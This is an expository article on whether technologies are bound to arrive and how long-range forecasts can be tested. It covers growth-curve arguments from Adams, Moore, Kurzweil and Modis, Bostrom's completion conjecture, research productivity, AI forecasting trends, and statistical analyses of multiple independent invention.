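# Is a technology ever bound to arrive, and can long-term forecasts of its arrival be tested?

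## What it means to say a technology is bound to arrive

Technological inevitability is the idea that some technologies will arrive no matter what anyone decides about them. People have believed this about the printing press and the automobile, and now believe it most often about artificial intelligence (AI). Most historians of technology reject the idea, but it remains common in public debate. Technology forecasting is the related practice of predicting when a technology will arrive, sometimes decades ahead.

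A person who says "Someone will build AI that can do every job, whatever we decide" is claiming that such an AI is possible, that somebody will build it, and that no law, treaty, boycott or loss of interest would prevent that. Listeners often also hear that it will happen fairly soon and that the AI will then take the jobs, although neither claim is in the sentence. Each claim after the first could be false even if the ones before it are true, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

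### Possible, probable and inevitable

A technology is possible if the laws of physics and the available materials permit it, and probable if it is more likely than not to arrive. Calling it inevitable is a stronger claim, because it means the technology will arrive whatever realistic choices people make.

An event can be very likely without being inevitable. Someone may be 99% sure that a neighbour will go to work tomorrow, even though the neighbour could stay at home, because that confidence rests on what the neighbour is likely to choose. A forecast that companies will build some machine because they want to, and because nobody is likely to stop them, also rests on likely choices. It gives no reason to think that nobody could stop them.

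A forecast may concern whether a technology arrives at all, whether it arrives by a given date, what form it takes, or how it affects people. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) gives an example about form. Household refrigerators could have burned natural gas, but they run on electric motors because the electric power industry influenced consumers' choices decades ago. The essay concludes that nothing in technological change is historically necessary, but the example doesn't support so broad a claim, because households would have had refrigerators with either design.

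The claims of inevitability that most people hear are about a technology's use and effects. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Eisikovits (2024) collected such claims from several fields: firms that do not adopt AI will fall behind, students who cannot use it will struggle to find work, and a country that does not invest in AI weapons will be at a disadvantage against China and Russia. He replied that smartphones and social media also seemed a fact of life until American school districts began to ban phones. That is a fair answer to a claim about how widely people must use a technology, but it has no bearing on whether anyone could have prevented the smartphone or whether someone will build more capable AI.

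### Four grades of arrival

"Arrival" can mean that someone has shown the technology to be possible, that a working example exists, that it is in wide use, or that it has had a large social effect. Decades can separate these stages, as they did for the video telephone. The table compares its history with the forecast "the video telephone will arrive by 1980".

| Grade of arrival | What happened | The forecast |
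|---|---|---|
| Shown possible | In 1927 Bell Laboratories sent live pictures with a telephone call from Washington to New York, in one direction only | Right |
| First working example | In 1930 the same company ran a two-way link between two buildings in New York; in 1936 the German post office opened public booths in Berlin and Leipzig | Right |
| Wide use | Video calling spread in the 2000s and 2010s, as software on computers and mobile phones | Wrong |
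| Large social effect | In 2020, during the pandemic, offices, schools and families came to depend on it | Wrong |

AT&T showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and opened a commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970. Its executives expected about a million sets by 1980, but the number in service peaked at a few hundred. A visitor to the fair who forecast video telephones by 1980 was right on the first two grades and decades too early on the others. The visitor would also have been wrong about the form, since people eventually adopted video calling as a program on devices they had bought for other reasons. Reaching one grade doesn't guarantee reaching the next. Concorde carried paying passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, but supersonic passenger flight has never come into wide use.

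The grades are harder to apply to AI because people disagree about what would count as a working example. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. Definitions differ over how wide the range must be, whether it includes physical work, and whether the standard is an average person or an expert. If one forecaster means a system that does most office work and another means one that can also repair a boiler, the same machine could fulfil the first forecast but not the second.

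### Inevitability as a matter of degree

Inevitability can be a matter of degree, though the word sounds absolute. In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposed that an outcome is contingent to the degree that it is sensitive to initial conditions, and necessary to the degree that it is not. Her definition is cleaner than the ordinary use of "contingent", the opposite of "inevitable" in historical writing. Ballinger (2008), in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, counted eight uses of the word, among them chance, free will, unpredictability and the mere dependence of one thing on another.

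*Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History* (Maar, 2014) distinguishes necessary from contingent causes by how much their effects depend on background conditions. A cause C is a necessary cause of an event E if it leads to an event of E's type under any of a set of differing conditions. C is a contingent cause if the conditions are all much alike and it still leads to quite different types of event, depending on which of them holds. Death is an extreme case of necessity, since every course a life can take ends in it. Most history lies somewhere between the extremes. Maar cites the historian Diane Kunz, who concluded that the United States would have fought much the same war in Vietnam had President Kennedy lived, and contrasts this with the argument that the Soviet Union would have lasted longer under a more cynical leader than Mikhail Gorbachev. If both are right, the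 war was less contingent than the Soviet collapse.

This definition distinguishes causation from necessity. A process can follow strict causal laws and still be highly contingent, because a small change at the start leads to a different outcome. Knowing whether the universe is deterministic therefore wouldn't tell us whether AGI is inevitable.

A technology was bound to arrive if no realistic change to history, such as removing an inventor, a company, a war or a government grant, would have prevented something of the same type from appearing. How close a technology comes to being inevitable therefore depends on which changes count as realistic. A technology that would have arrived without any one inventor might not have arrived under a fifty-year worldwide ban, and people who disagree about inevitability are often disagreeing about whether such a ban is realistic.

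The answer also depends on how specifically the technology is described. Maar points out that many causal chains could have led to the fall of the Roman Republic, while Mark Antony's choices may have depended on his passion for Cleopatra. Similarly, the arrival of "a machine that computes" depends much less on the details of history than the arrival of "the IBM personal computer".

A claim of inevitability also needs a starting point. *Inevitability in History* (1971), an essay in the journal *Philosophic Exchange*, analyses historians' statements of inevitability as linking two events, the earlier of which guaranteed the later. On this analysis, both events must have happened. A forecaster cannot meet that requirement, because the technology has not yet arrived, but can still name the earlier event. Otherwise, "AI is inevitable" could mean that it has been inevitable since the invention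 of the transistor, or only since companies began spending on the present scale.

The last thing to specify is the time span. *On Inevitability* (2026), a blog post, argues against the belief that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is bound to arrive. It objects that "inevitable", with no number of years attached, covers the whole future of humanity, over which almost anything will happen, including extinction. People then go from "it will come eventually" to "so we may as well build it now", which is like reasoning that since one must die someday, one may as well die today. The post proposes calling a technology "n-inevitable" if it is bound to arrive within n years. It argues that AGI is not 5-inevitable and superintelligence is not 10-inevitable, because in practice two companies in one city push the frontier forward, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars and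 with little political power to resist regulation.

The count of two is debatable, but the argument depends only on the number being small. If only a few organisations can do the work, a few decisions would be enough to change the outcome. The argument therefore seems strong over five or ten years, but it is weaker over fifty or a hundred, because costs may fall and more organisations may become able to do the work.

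### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) states a version of inevitability with no time limit, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then humanity will obtain all important basic capabilities "that could be obtained through some possible technology".

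The idea concerns capabilities, which are broader than devices. Crossing an ocean in a few hours is a capability, and a particular aircraft is one means to it. Bostrom finds the idea plausible because, if nobody funds the direct route to a capability, either an indirect route turns up or general progress makes the direct one so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where one pours the sand determines where the piles rise first, but with enough sand the whole box fills.

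Bostrom grants that the conjecture could be false even if research continues. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so. A permanent, well-enforced ban would be an example of the second case. The sand analogy allows for this, because sand can't fill a corner of the box that has a lid over it. Anyone who cites the conjecture to show that a lasting ban is impossible is therefore assuming what they need to prove.

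The conjecture also has a condition, that development does not cease. Development would cease if humanity died out, and it might cease under a very stable political order that favored the status quo, a possibility that Bostrom discusses. Even if the condition is met and the conjecture is true, it does not determine the order in which capabilities arrive, their dates, the laws and customs that surround them, or whether anyone uses them. In terms of the four grades, the conjecture extends only to the first working example. It is even consistent with a history in which the Industrial Revolution never happened and inventions came slowly.

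In a 2002 paper quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, though people can affect how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He thought a watertight ban would be difficult at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. Advanced AI does not clearly fit that description, because it depends on chips that very few factories can make. Nielsen objects that a technology's commercial potential is not fixed, since public opposition can raise its cost until nobody builds it.

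### Which kind of determinism the claim needs

Critics usually call claims like these "technological determinism". The label covers a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic, shapes society, or both. The political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted the family into three in 1990:

- On the norm-based account, technology dominates a society because its members have come to judge everything by efficiency and productivity, and no longer ask ethical or political questions about it.
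- On the unintended-consequences account, technology escapes control because nobody can foresee all that it will do.
- On the nomological account, from the Greek word for law, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology fix what comes next, and society changes accordingly, whatever people want.

Bimber thought that only the nomological account deserved to be called determinism. A claim that a technology is inevitable needs a weaker form of the first half of that account. Each step in the technology's development must bring the next within reach, and somebody must take that next step under every realistic course of choices. The claim needs the second half, about society, only if it extends to the technology's effects. The other two accounts don't establish inevitability. People who value efficiency above everything may come to value something else more, and people could have declined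 a technology even if nobody foresaw its effects.

### Whether and when

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the date it concerns. A forecast is long-range if its horizon is ten years or more. Forecasts can become more reliable as the horizon lengthens, as an example from Bostrom shows. Perhaps nobody can say where a traveller will be one hour into a journey, but anyone who knows the route can say that she will have reached her destination after five hours. The example works because the destination is fixed, and people who call a technology inevitable claim that its eventual arrival is fixed too.

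Some notation helps separate whether a technology will arrive from when. Let w be any realistic course of human choices from a given date s, and let T(w) be the date the technology arrives in that course, with T(w) infinite if it never does. The technology is inevitable if T(w) is finite for every w, and n-inevitable if T(w) is never later than s + n. It is datable if T(w) is about the same in all likely courses. An inevitable technology is undatable if its arrival dates in the likely courses are centuries apart. A datable technology is avoidable if it never arrives in some less likely but realistic course.

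Predictions of a "singularity", an abrupt transformation that machine intelligence would bring about, show that whether a technology will arrive is a separate question from when. Bostrom observed that the expected date had receded by roughly a year per year. The statistician I. J. Good, writing in 1965, expected the singularity before 2000; the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, writing in 1993, before 2023; and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, writing in 2005, by 2045. A missed date is evidence against the predicted timing but doesn't refute the belief that the event will eventually happen. In a shorter chapter of the same year and title, Bostrom therefore asks doubters whether they doubt that the technology is ultimately feasible or only that it will arrive on the predicted timescale. The same question exposes a weakness in the believers' position, because a prediction without a date can't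 be refuted by the event failing to happen by any particular time.

The Moon landing is a case of the opposite kind. In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed that the United States land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 did so in July 1969. Congress could have refused to fund the program in any year between, and nobody can say when a landing would have happened without that funding.

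## The argument from growth curves

People who expect a technology to arrive often point to a graph. The argument behind the graph has three premises:

- Some measure of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, has grown exponentially, which means that it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period.
- The growth will continue.
- Once the measure reaches a certain level, the technology will exist.

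If all three are true, the technology will arrive, and anyone who knows the growth rate can calculate the date. But this shows that the technology is inevitable only if the growth would continue whatever choices people might realistically make.

### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

The American historian Henry Adams made an early version of the argument in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904). World coal output had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and Adams took this rate as a measure of society's progress. He checked it against the power of ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the ocean on a ship with 30,000-horsepower engines, and halving that figure for every ten years back gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. He then extended the law of acceleration to human thought, though he had no figures for it, and concluded that every American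 who lived to the year 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

In a 1909 essay, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams divided history into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, was the square root of the length of the one before. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years led to a Mechanical Phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase would then last about seventeen and a half years and an Ethereal Phase about four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase ran for another century, the limit would come in about 2025. Adams also used a similar rule of squares to represent the progress of the twentieth century as "a straight line to infinity".

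The dates depend on the unit of time. The square root of 300 is about 17, so the Electric Phase lasts 17 years. But 300 years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60, so the same phase would last 60 months, or five years. Coal output also failed to follow the trend. Doubling every ten years would have multiplied it about a thousandfold during the twentieth century, but it grew less than tenfold. Adams had considered this possibility in 1904, when he wrote that if the mind behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth.

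### Moore's law and Kurzweil's cascade

Modern versions of the argument usually start from computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. The trend became known as Moore's law and lasted for decades. The chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* in Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) puts the growth between 1971 and 2014 at about two-million-fold.

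Whether the trend continues depends on the measure. Moore also described a fall in the cost of each transistor. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer at Berkeley who sits on Intel's board, told Becker that this cost has risen in the most recent generations of chips. The number of transistors in a package is still growing exponentially, partly because manufacturers now stack them in layers. Liu expects this exponential growth to last until the end of the 2020s.

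In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) extended the trend to technology as a whole. He argued that it progresses exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next and because successful technologies attract more resources. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought on 49 twentieth-century machines. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Chips were the fifth technology in this series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

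Kurzweil accepted that Moore's law would end by 2019 at the latest, because transistors would be only a few atoms wide, but he argued that the overall trend would continue. In his view, each technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially and then leveling off as engineers exhaust its potential, after which a new technology takes over. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil described the result as a cascade of S-curves.

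A cascade can be exponential overall. Suppose each technology has a ceiling a thousand times higher than the last, and a new one takes over every 20 years. Performance then grows a thousandfold every 20 years, which is a doubling about every two years, even though each technology levels off. But if the gaps between technologies grow longer, or each one improves on its predecessor by less, the overall curve levels off too. The argument therefore depends on future inventions arriving on schedule, which is close to what it was supposed to prove.

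In computing, the successors arrived on schedule several times in a row, but the history of travel shows that such a run can end. For thousands of years nobody could reliably go faster than a horse. Trains, cars, aircraft and rockets then raised the speed record exponentially until May 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour on the way back from the Moon. As *Machines of Loving Grace* points out, no technology after the rocket made it easier to go faster, and the record stood for more than half a century. Kurzweil's candidate for the sixth computing technology, three-dimensional circuits made of carbon nanotubes, has not replaced silicon.

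### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

The simplest S-curve is the logistic. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, derives it from the rule that growth is proportional both to what a process has already achieved and to what remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply slowly at first because there are few of them, and slowly at the end because little grass is left. The logistic and its matching exponential are:

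Logistic: X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Exponential: E(t) = M · e^(a(t − t₀))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which the logistic reaches half the ceiling, and a is the initial growth rate. Dividing the first formula by the second gives

X / E = 1 − X / M

The logistic therefore falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. The gap is 1% at one hundredth of the ceiling, 10% at one tenth, and 50% at half. If a quantity starts out doubling every two years, the gap is still only 1% about 13 years before the midpoint and 10% about six years before it.

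Errors in the data can easily hide a gap of 1%. A forecaster also doesn't know the matching exponential and has to fit one to the data, which hides more of the gap. In a real case from Modis, an exponential fitted the total amount of oil the United States had produced about as well as a logistic did until 1951, although by then the total had reached about 20% of the logistic's ceiling.

Fitting a logistic curve to early data doesn't solve the problem, because the data give little information about the height of the ceiling. Modis fitted one to world population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1,750 billion people, which the world would reach around 2700. He put the uncertainty at up to 75% either way. The United Nations expects a peak of about ten billion around 2080.

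Forecasters do not always need to know the ceiling, however. Let L be the level of the measure at which the technology exists. If L is below M, the logistic still reaches it, at the date

t = t₀ + (1/a) · ln(L / (M − L))

When L is a small fraction of M, this date is almost the same as the one the exponential gives. When L equals or exceeds M, the technology never arrives by this route. A critic therefore has to show that exponential growth will end below the level that matters, not just that it must end, which hardly anyone disputes.

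A hyperbola, unlike either of these curves, becomes infinite on a particular date, because its growth rate rises as the quantity grows. In 1960 researchers at the University of Illinois found that world population had followed a hyperbola for two thousand years, and calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. They were joking, since they knew the trend would break. Population growth peaked at 2.2% a year in 1963, and when the day came a little over eight billion people were alive. Kurzweil uses "singularity" less literally, to mean that change will become too fast for unaided humans to follow, and grants that growth rates will remain finite.

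### The dispute between Kurzweil and Modis

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a professional forecaster, is Kurzweil's most persistent critic, and Kurzweil's best-known book relies partly on data Modis collected. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the rivalry as almost entirely a dispute about which curve to fit. Kurzweil agrees that his exponentials will eventually level off, but says this will happen too late to matter.

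In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), Modis says why he thinks growth that looks explosive will soon slow. When a process has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is already 15% above it, a difference that is hard to overlook. Below about 10% of its ceiling, a process is too small to have a serious effect on society. So a trend that still looks exponential but has begun to look explosive must be at 10% to 13% of its ceiling, with only seven to ten times its present size left to grow.

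The argument's weak step is the claim about seedlings, because one percent of a very high ceiling may be enough to transform a society. Modis also acknowledges that an exponential has no point at which it turns explosive, because the apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes. Unless there is reason to think that growth has already reached at least 10% of its ceiling, the argument sets no limit on future growth.

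Modis's forecast for transistors turned out badly. In 2012 he expected the number on a microprocessor to grow by a factor of less than eight before levelling off in the 2020s. The newest chip on his graph, an Intel processor from that year, had about 3 billion transistors, so his forecast allowed for at most about 25 billion. In 2022 Nvidia released the H100, an AI chip with 80 billion. The comparison is rough because the H100 is a different kind of processor, but doubling every two years from the Intel chip would have given about 100 billion, which is much closer.

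The internet is a better test of S-curves, because the share of a population that is online can't exceed 100%. Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, found growth slowing everywhere, with 68% of Americans, 45% of Europeans and 8% of everyone else online, and declared the boom years over. His fitted curve levelled off at about 72% in the United States. A plateau was a reasonable guess, since Pew surveys that year also found the American internet population growing slowly. But according to Fisher and Severini, American use is now about 92% and still rising. In 2012 Modis forecast that use outside the United States and the European Union would reach a ceiling of 33% in ten years, with a further wave of growth later, but well over half of the people there are now online.

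Modis did choose a curve of the right shape. Asymco's *On the future of the internet and everything* (2014), an analyst's blog post, plotted internet use by country and found that it followed a roughly logistic path nearly everywhere, with differences mainly in timing. Yet Modis missed the American ceiling by at least 20 percentage points, even though most of the growth had already happened when he made his forecast. Someone forecasting a technology in its first few years has much less data.

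Modis also objects to Kurzweil's cascade. He argues that successive S-curves, separated by slow periods, fit inside a larger S-curve that also levels off. Chemists discovered the stable elements, for example, in four bursts over three centuries. This shows that a cascade can end, though the one in computing may still be far from doing so.

Both men also applied their curves to the history of the universe, though it is doubtful that anything measurable there has grown exponentially. Modis gathered 302 milestones from published timelines, starting with the Big Bang, and grouped them into 28, which become more frequent towards the present. An exponential curve fitted to them predicted further milestones as important as the internet in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and one every six days by 2022, which did not happen. A logistic curve predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078.

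Modis wondered whether the crowding of milestones was an illusion, since people remember more events from the recent past than from the distant past. *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the same objection to Kurzweil's lists, which leave out gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the germ theory of disease. Kurzweil has a good answer for computers. He told Lanier that adding more machines to the graph makes the trend clearer, and that no calculating device of 1901 offers better value than one of 2001. Nobody can run a similar check on milestones, because there is no agreed way to count them.

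### The rising cost of steady growth

Even a perfectly steady trend may be getting harder to sustain. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate that a given amount of research effort produces:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research productivity in the United States has been halving about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Productivity fell faster in computer chip research. Keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, a doubling roughly every ten years.

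*Machines of Loving Grace* concludes that Moore's law is an example of diminishing returns, not the accelerating returns that Kurzweil's law describes. That is correct if "returns" means what a fixed investment yields. But the number of transistors kept doubling because companies kept spending more, and Kurzweil includes rising investment among the causes of growth when he states his law. Fisher and Severini contrast the halving of research productivity with the doubling that believers in rapid change would expect, but the two figures measure different things, since output per researcher can fall while total output grows exponentially.

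The finding is a bigger problem for the claim that growth will continue. Spending on research cannot keep doubling indefinitely, since it would eventually take up the whole economy. One reply is that AI could do the research, so that effort could grow without more people or a larger share of income. I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and Kurzweil expects something similar. This could keep a trend going once AI does much of the research, but people have to supply the effort until then, so the reply doesn't show that AI will get that far.

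The finding also shows how much a trend depends on people's choices. Companies raised their spending on chips for four decades because they expected to profit and treated Moore's law as a target. If they had kept spending at its 1971 level, the number of transistors would have grown far more slowly. A growth curve is therefore evidence about what happens while people keep increasing their effort, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

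### From computing power to capability

The premise that links the measure to the technology receives the least attention. Kurzweil estimated in 2005 that a computer would need between 10^14 and 10^16 operations per second to do everything a human brain does, and expected supercomputers to reach that range by about 2010. He was nearly right about the hardware, since a Japanese supercomputer passed the top of the range in 2011, but no machine with human abilities appeared that year.

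Kurzweil said that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to come from detailed brain scans, which he thought would improve exponentially. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, the sharpest non-invasive scans of living brains in 2024 were little better than those of 2000. AI improved enormously in those years, but mainly because researchers trained artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. No one could have learned from Kurzweil's graph of computing power which method would work or how much computing it would need.

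The required level is very uncertain. A 2008 study that Bostrom co-wrote suggested that the brain's computing power could be ten million times Kurzweil's highest estimate. At one doubling every two years, growing by a factor of ten million takes about 46 years. Because the growth is exponential, even an error that large in the required level shifts the forecast date by only decades. But the growth would have to continue for those extra decades, and it might stop before then.

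Capability may also grow much more slowly than computing power. *Machines of Loving Grace* cites a 2022 study by researchers at MIT and the University of Brasilia, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in forecasting the weather, predicting how proteins fold, finding oil, and playing chess and Go. This counts against a sudden explosion of intelligence. It doesn't rule out eventual arrival, because linear improvement also reaches any fixed level if it continues long enough.

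One way round the problem is to measure what AI systems can do instead of the computing power behind them. Most test scores are poorly suited to this because they can't exceed 100%, so they must level off even if the systems keep improving. In 2025 the research organisation METR used a measure with no upper limit, which was the length of the software tasks that AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace may have increased in 2024.

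In the same year, Fisher and Severini gathered reasons to expect a slowdown. Productivity growth has fallen in most industrialised countries for several decades. Some economists trace this partly to bottlenecks, in which slow innovation in one industry holds back every industry that depends on it. Others expect AI to bring smaller gains in work such as management and design, where quality is hard to measure.

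These findings are compatible because they use different measures. METR's tasks mostly have answers a computer can check, while the economists look at output across whole economies. Progress on software tasks could be accelerating and still be slow to show up in national productivity.

A forecaster who uses METR's trend to date AGI must also choose what length of task would count as AGI, and could reasonably choose a month or a year. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, the choice changes the date by only about two years. It matters far more whether a system that can do a year of programming can also do a year of any other job.

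## The argument from repeated independent invention

Another argument for inevitability is that people who have never heard of each other often make the same invention at about the same time. Supporters infer that the invention depended on the knowledge, tools and needs the inventors shared, and not on any one of them. If one inventor had died young, another would have done the work. They conclude that a technology is bound to arrive once its prerequisites exist.

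Sociologists call such inventions multiples. An invention that only one person or group made is a singleton.

### From Ogburn and Thomas to Merton

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed about 150 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. The technology writer Kevin Kelly reports in "Convergence", a chapter of *What Technology Wants* (2010), that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men each claimed to be the sole inventor of the steamboat, and at least six claimed the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

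In *Social Change*, Allport (1924) analysed the theory of culture behind Ogburn's list. Human bodies have hardly changed since the last ice age, while culture has changed enormously. Ogburn concluded that culture develops by its own laws and makes inventions inevitable by supplying the materials and ideas inventors draw on.

Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, collected about 260 multiples. In 1961 he argued that multiples are the normal case and that singletons are the exceptions that need explaining. He even proposed "that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). The chemist Henry Cavendish, for example, left many discoveries unpublished, and other people later made them again. Researchers also tend to abandon a problem when they hear somebody else has solved it, so a discovery that several people were about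 to make can be recorded as a singleton. Kelly cites the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who wrote in 1949 that he had dropped a set of questions after seeing other authors start on them.

This reasoning makes Merton's proposal hard to refute, because a supporter can claim that any singleton would have been a multiple if news of the first discovery hadn't stopped other people's work. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, made the more modest claim that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The last condition means that inevitability can depend on governments, companies and the public, because they can affect which problems people work on.

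### The Mechanize essay

Three members of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, make the most sweeping recent version of the argument in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare technology to a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones. They argue that people discover this tree rather than design it, so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses.

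The argument's best example is aluminium. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, without knowing of each other, found the process that still produces the world's supply. Both dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passed an electric current through it. The jet engine is nearly as good an example. Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran his in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain in April.

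The telephone is the most famous case but a weaker one. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a formal notice of an invention still in progress. The designs were almost identical, but the caveat does not show that Gray had a working telephone.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that inventions follow quickly once they are possible. They estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 became available around 2020, and the model was trained in 2022. The example shows that one company moved fast when it wanted to, but it is not a case of independent invention. The computing power also existed partly because companies had chosen to pay for it.

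The image of a tree supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it in the essay. If one invention requires another, that sets the earliest date at which the later one can arrive, but inevitability requires a date by which it must arrive. One of the essay's examples is that nobody could invent the telescope before learning to grind lenses. Craftsmen in Italy were making spectacles by about 1300, but the first known patent application for a telescope dates from 1608. Early lenses may have been too poor for a telescope, which would shorten the delay, but the example still shows only that lens grinding had to come first.

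### How many inventions people miss

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that chance alone could lead several people to make the same invention independently. He imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some apples would have several hands on them and others would have none. The apples stand for the inventions possible in some period, and the hands for successful attempts to make them.

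Let λ be the average number of independent discoveries per possible invention. If the discoveries fall at random, the share of possible inventions that exactly k people make follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

The share that nobody makes is P(0) = e^(−λ). The table gives the results for an average of one and an average of three.

| Average discoveries per possible invention | Never made | Made once | Made more than once | Multiples as a share of known inventions |
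|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

The figures in the last column are higher than those in the one before it because historians can count only the inventions that somebody made. With an average of one, about two in five known inventions would be multiples, and historians might conclude that inventions are bound to come, even though people would have missed over a third of the possible ones. With an average of three, that conclusion would be nearly right.

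The psychologist Dean Simonton tested the model on the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. The model predicted almost all the variation in how many inventions had two discoverers, three, four and so on. In *Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton summarises the work as showing that a large proportion of possible inventions fail completely and that progress in science and technology is largely indeterminate. In a later study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, Simonton found that chance was the best-supported explanation, followed by the shared conditions of the time.

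Kelly cites the same research for the opposite conclusion. He takes the Poisson pattern to show that inventors are interchangeable, as they would be if the inventions had to happen. Both readings are possible because chance might decide only who makes an invention, or also whether anyone makes it.

The lists cannot settle this, because a list of multiples leaves out inventions made only once and those nobody made. Analysts have to infer the numbers of both from the model, so their estimates depend on the model being right. In a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the ratio of triples to doubles is λ/3. A list with one triple for every three doubles therefore implies that each possible invention was made once on average, and that people missed 37% of possible inventions.

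One doubtful assumption is that every possible invention has the same chance of being discovered. Suppose that half are obvious, with an average of three discoveries each, and half are obscure, with an average of 0.1. People then miss 48% of all possible inventions, yet 77% of the known ones are multiples, because about nine in ten known inventions come from the obvious half. The rate of multiples among famous inventions can therefore be high even if people miss a great many others.

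Another assumption weakens Simonton's conclusion. The model gives each invention a fixed number of chances and counts it as a failure if none succeeds, but in reality people can keep trying. If they continue until somebody succeeds, and an average of 0.54 others per invention succeed independently before hearing the news, 42% of inventions are multiples, as in the first row of the table, even though people eventually make every possible invention. Doubles and triples are 32% and 9% of known inventions in this version, close to the 29% and 10% in Price's. Data on multiples therefore can't reliably show whether people miss a third of possible inventions or none.

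### How common multiples are

Lists of multiples also don't show how common multiples are, because their compilers went looking for them. Estimating the rate requires a list of inventions chosen for some other reason. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) took about 190 inventions dated between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for independent efforts at each.

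In 105 cases, or 55%, more than one person or group had described a workable idea, made a serious attempt or succeeded. In 72 cases, or 38%, there were several successes or near-successes. The larger figure includes the transistor because Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, two decades before Bell Laboratories made its transistor. He probably never built his device, and it almost certainly wouldn't have worked with the materials of the time. Potter found no clear change in the overall rate of repeated invention over time and little difference between fields.

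The patent scholar Lemley makes the stronger claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show nearly all were invented by more than one person or team at about the same time. Potter found a considerably lower share, even when counting unbuilt designs and failed attempts.

Independent discovery is much less common in ordinary research. Clancy reviewed several attempts to measure it in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of scientists, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average project was half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, where teams register protein structures before publishing, found independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of United States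 patents. Clancy estimated from patent rejections that at most about 8% of patented inventions are reinvented within a decade.

These rates imply that many discoveries would not soon have been made by someone else. If the chance that somebody else makes a discovery is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody else makes it within 20 years is 54% to 67% (0.97^20 to 0.98^20). At 10% a year, it is 12%. Clancy thinks 10% is plausible for important ideas, because they attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

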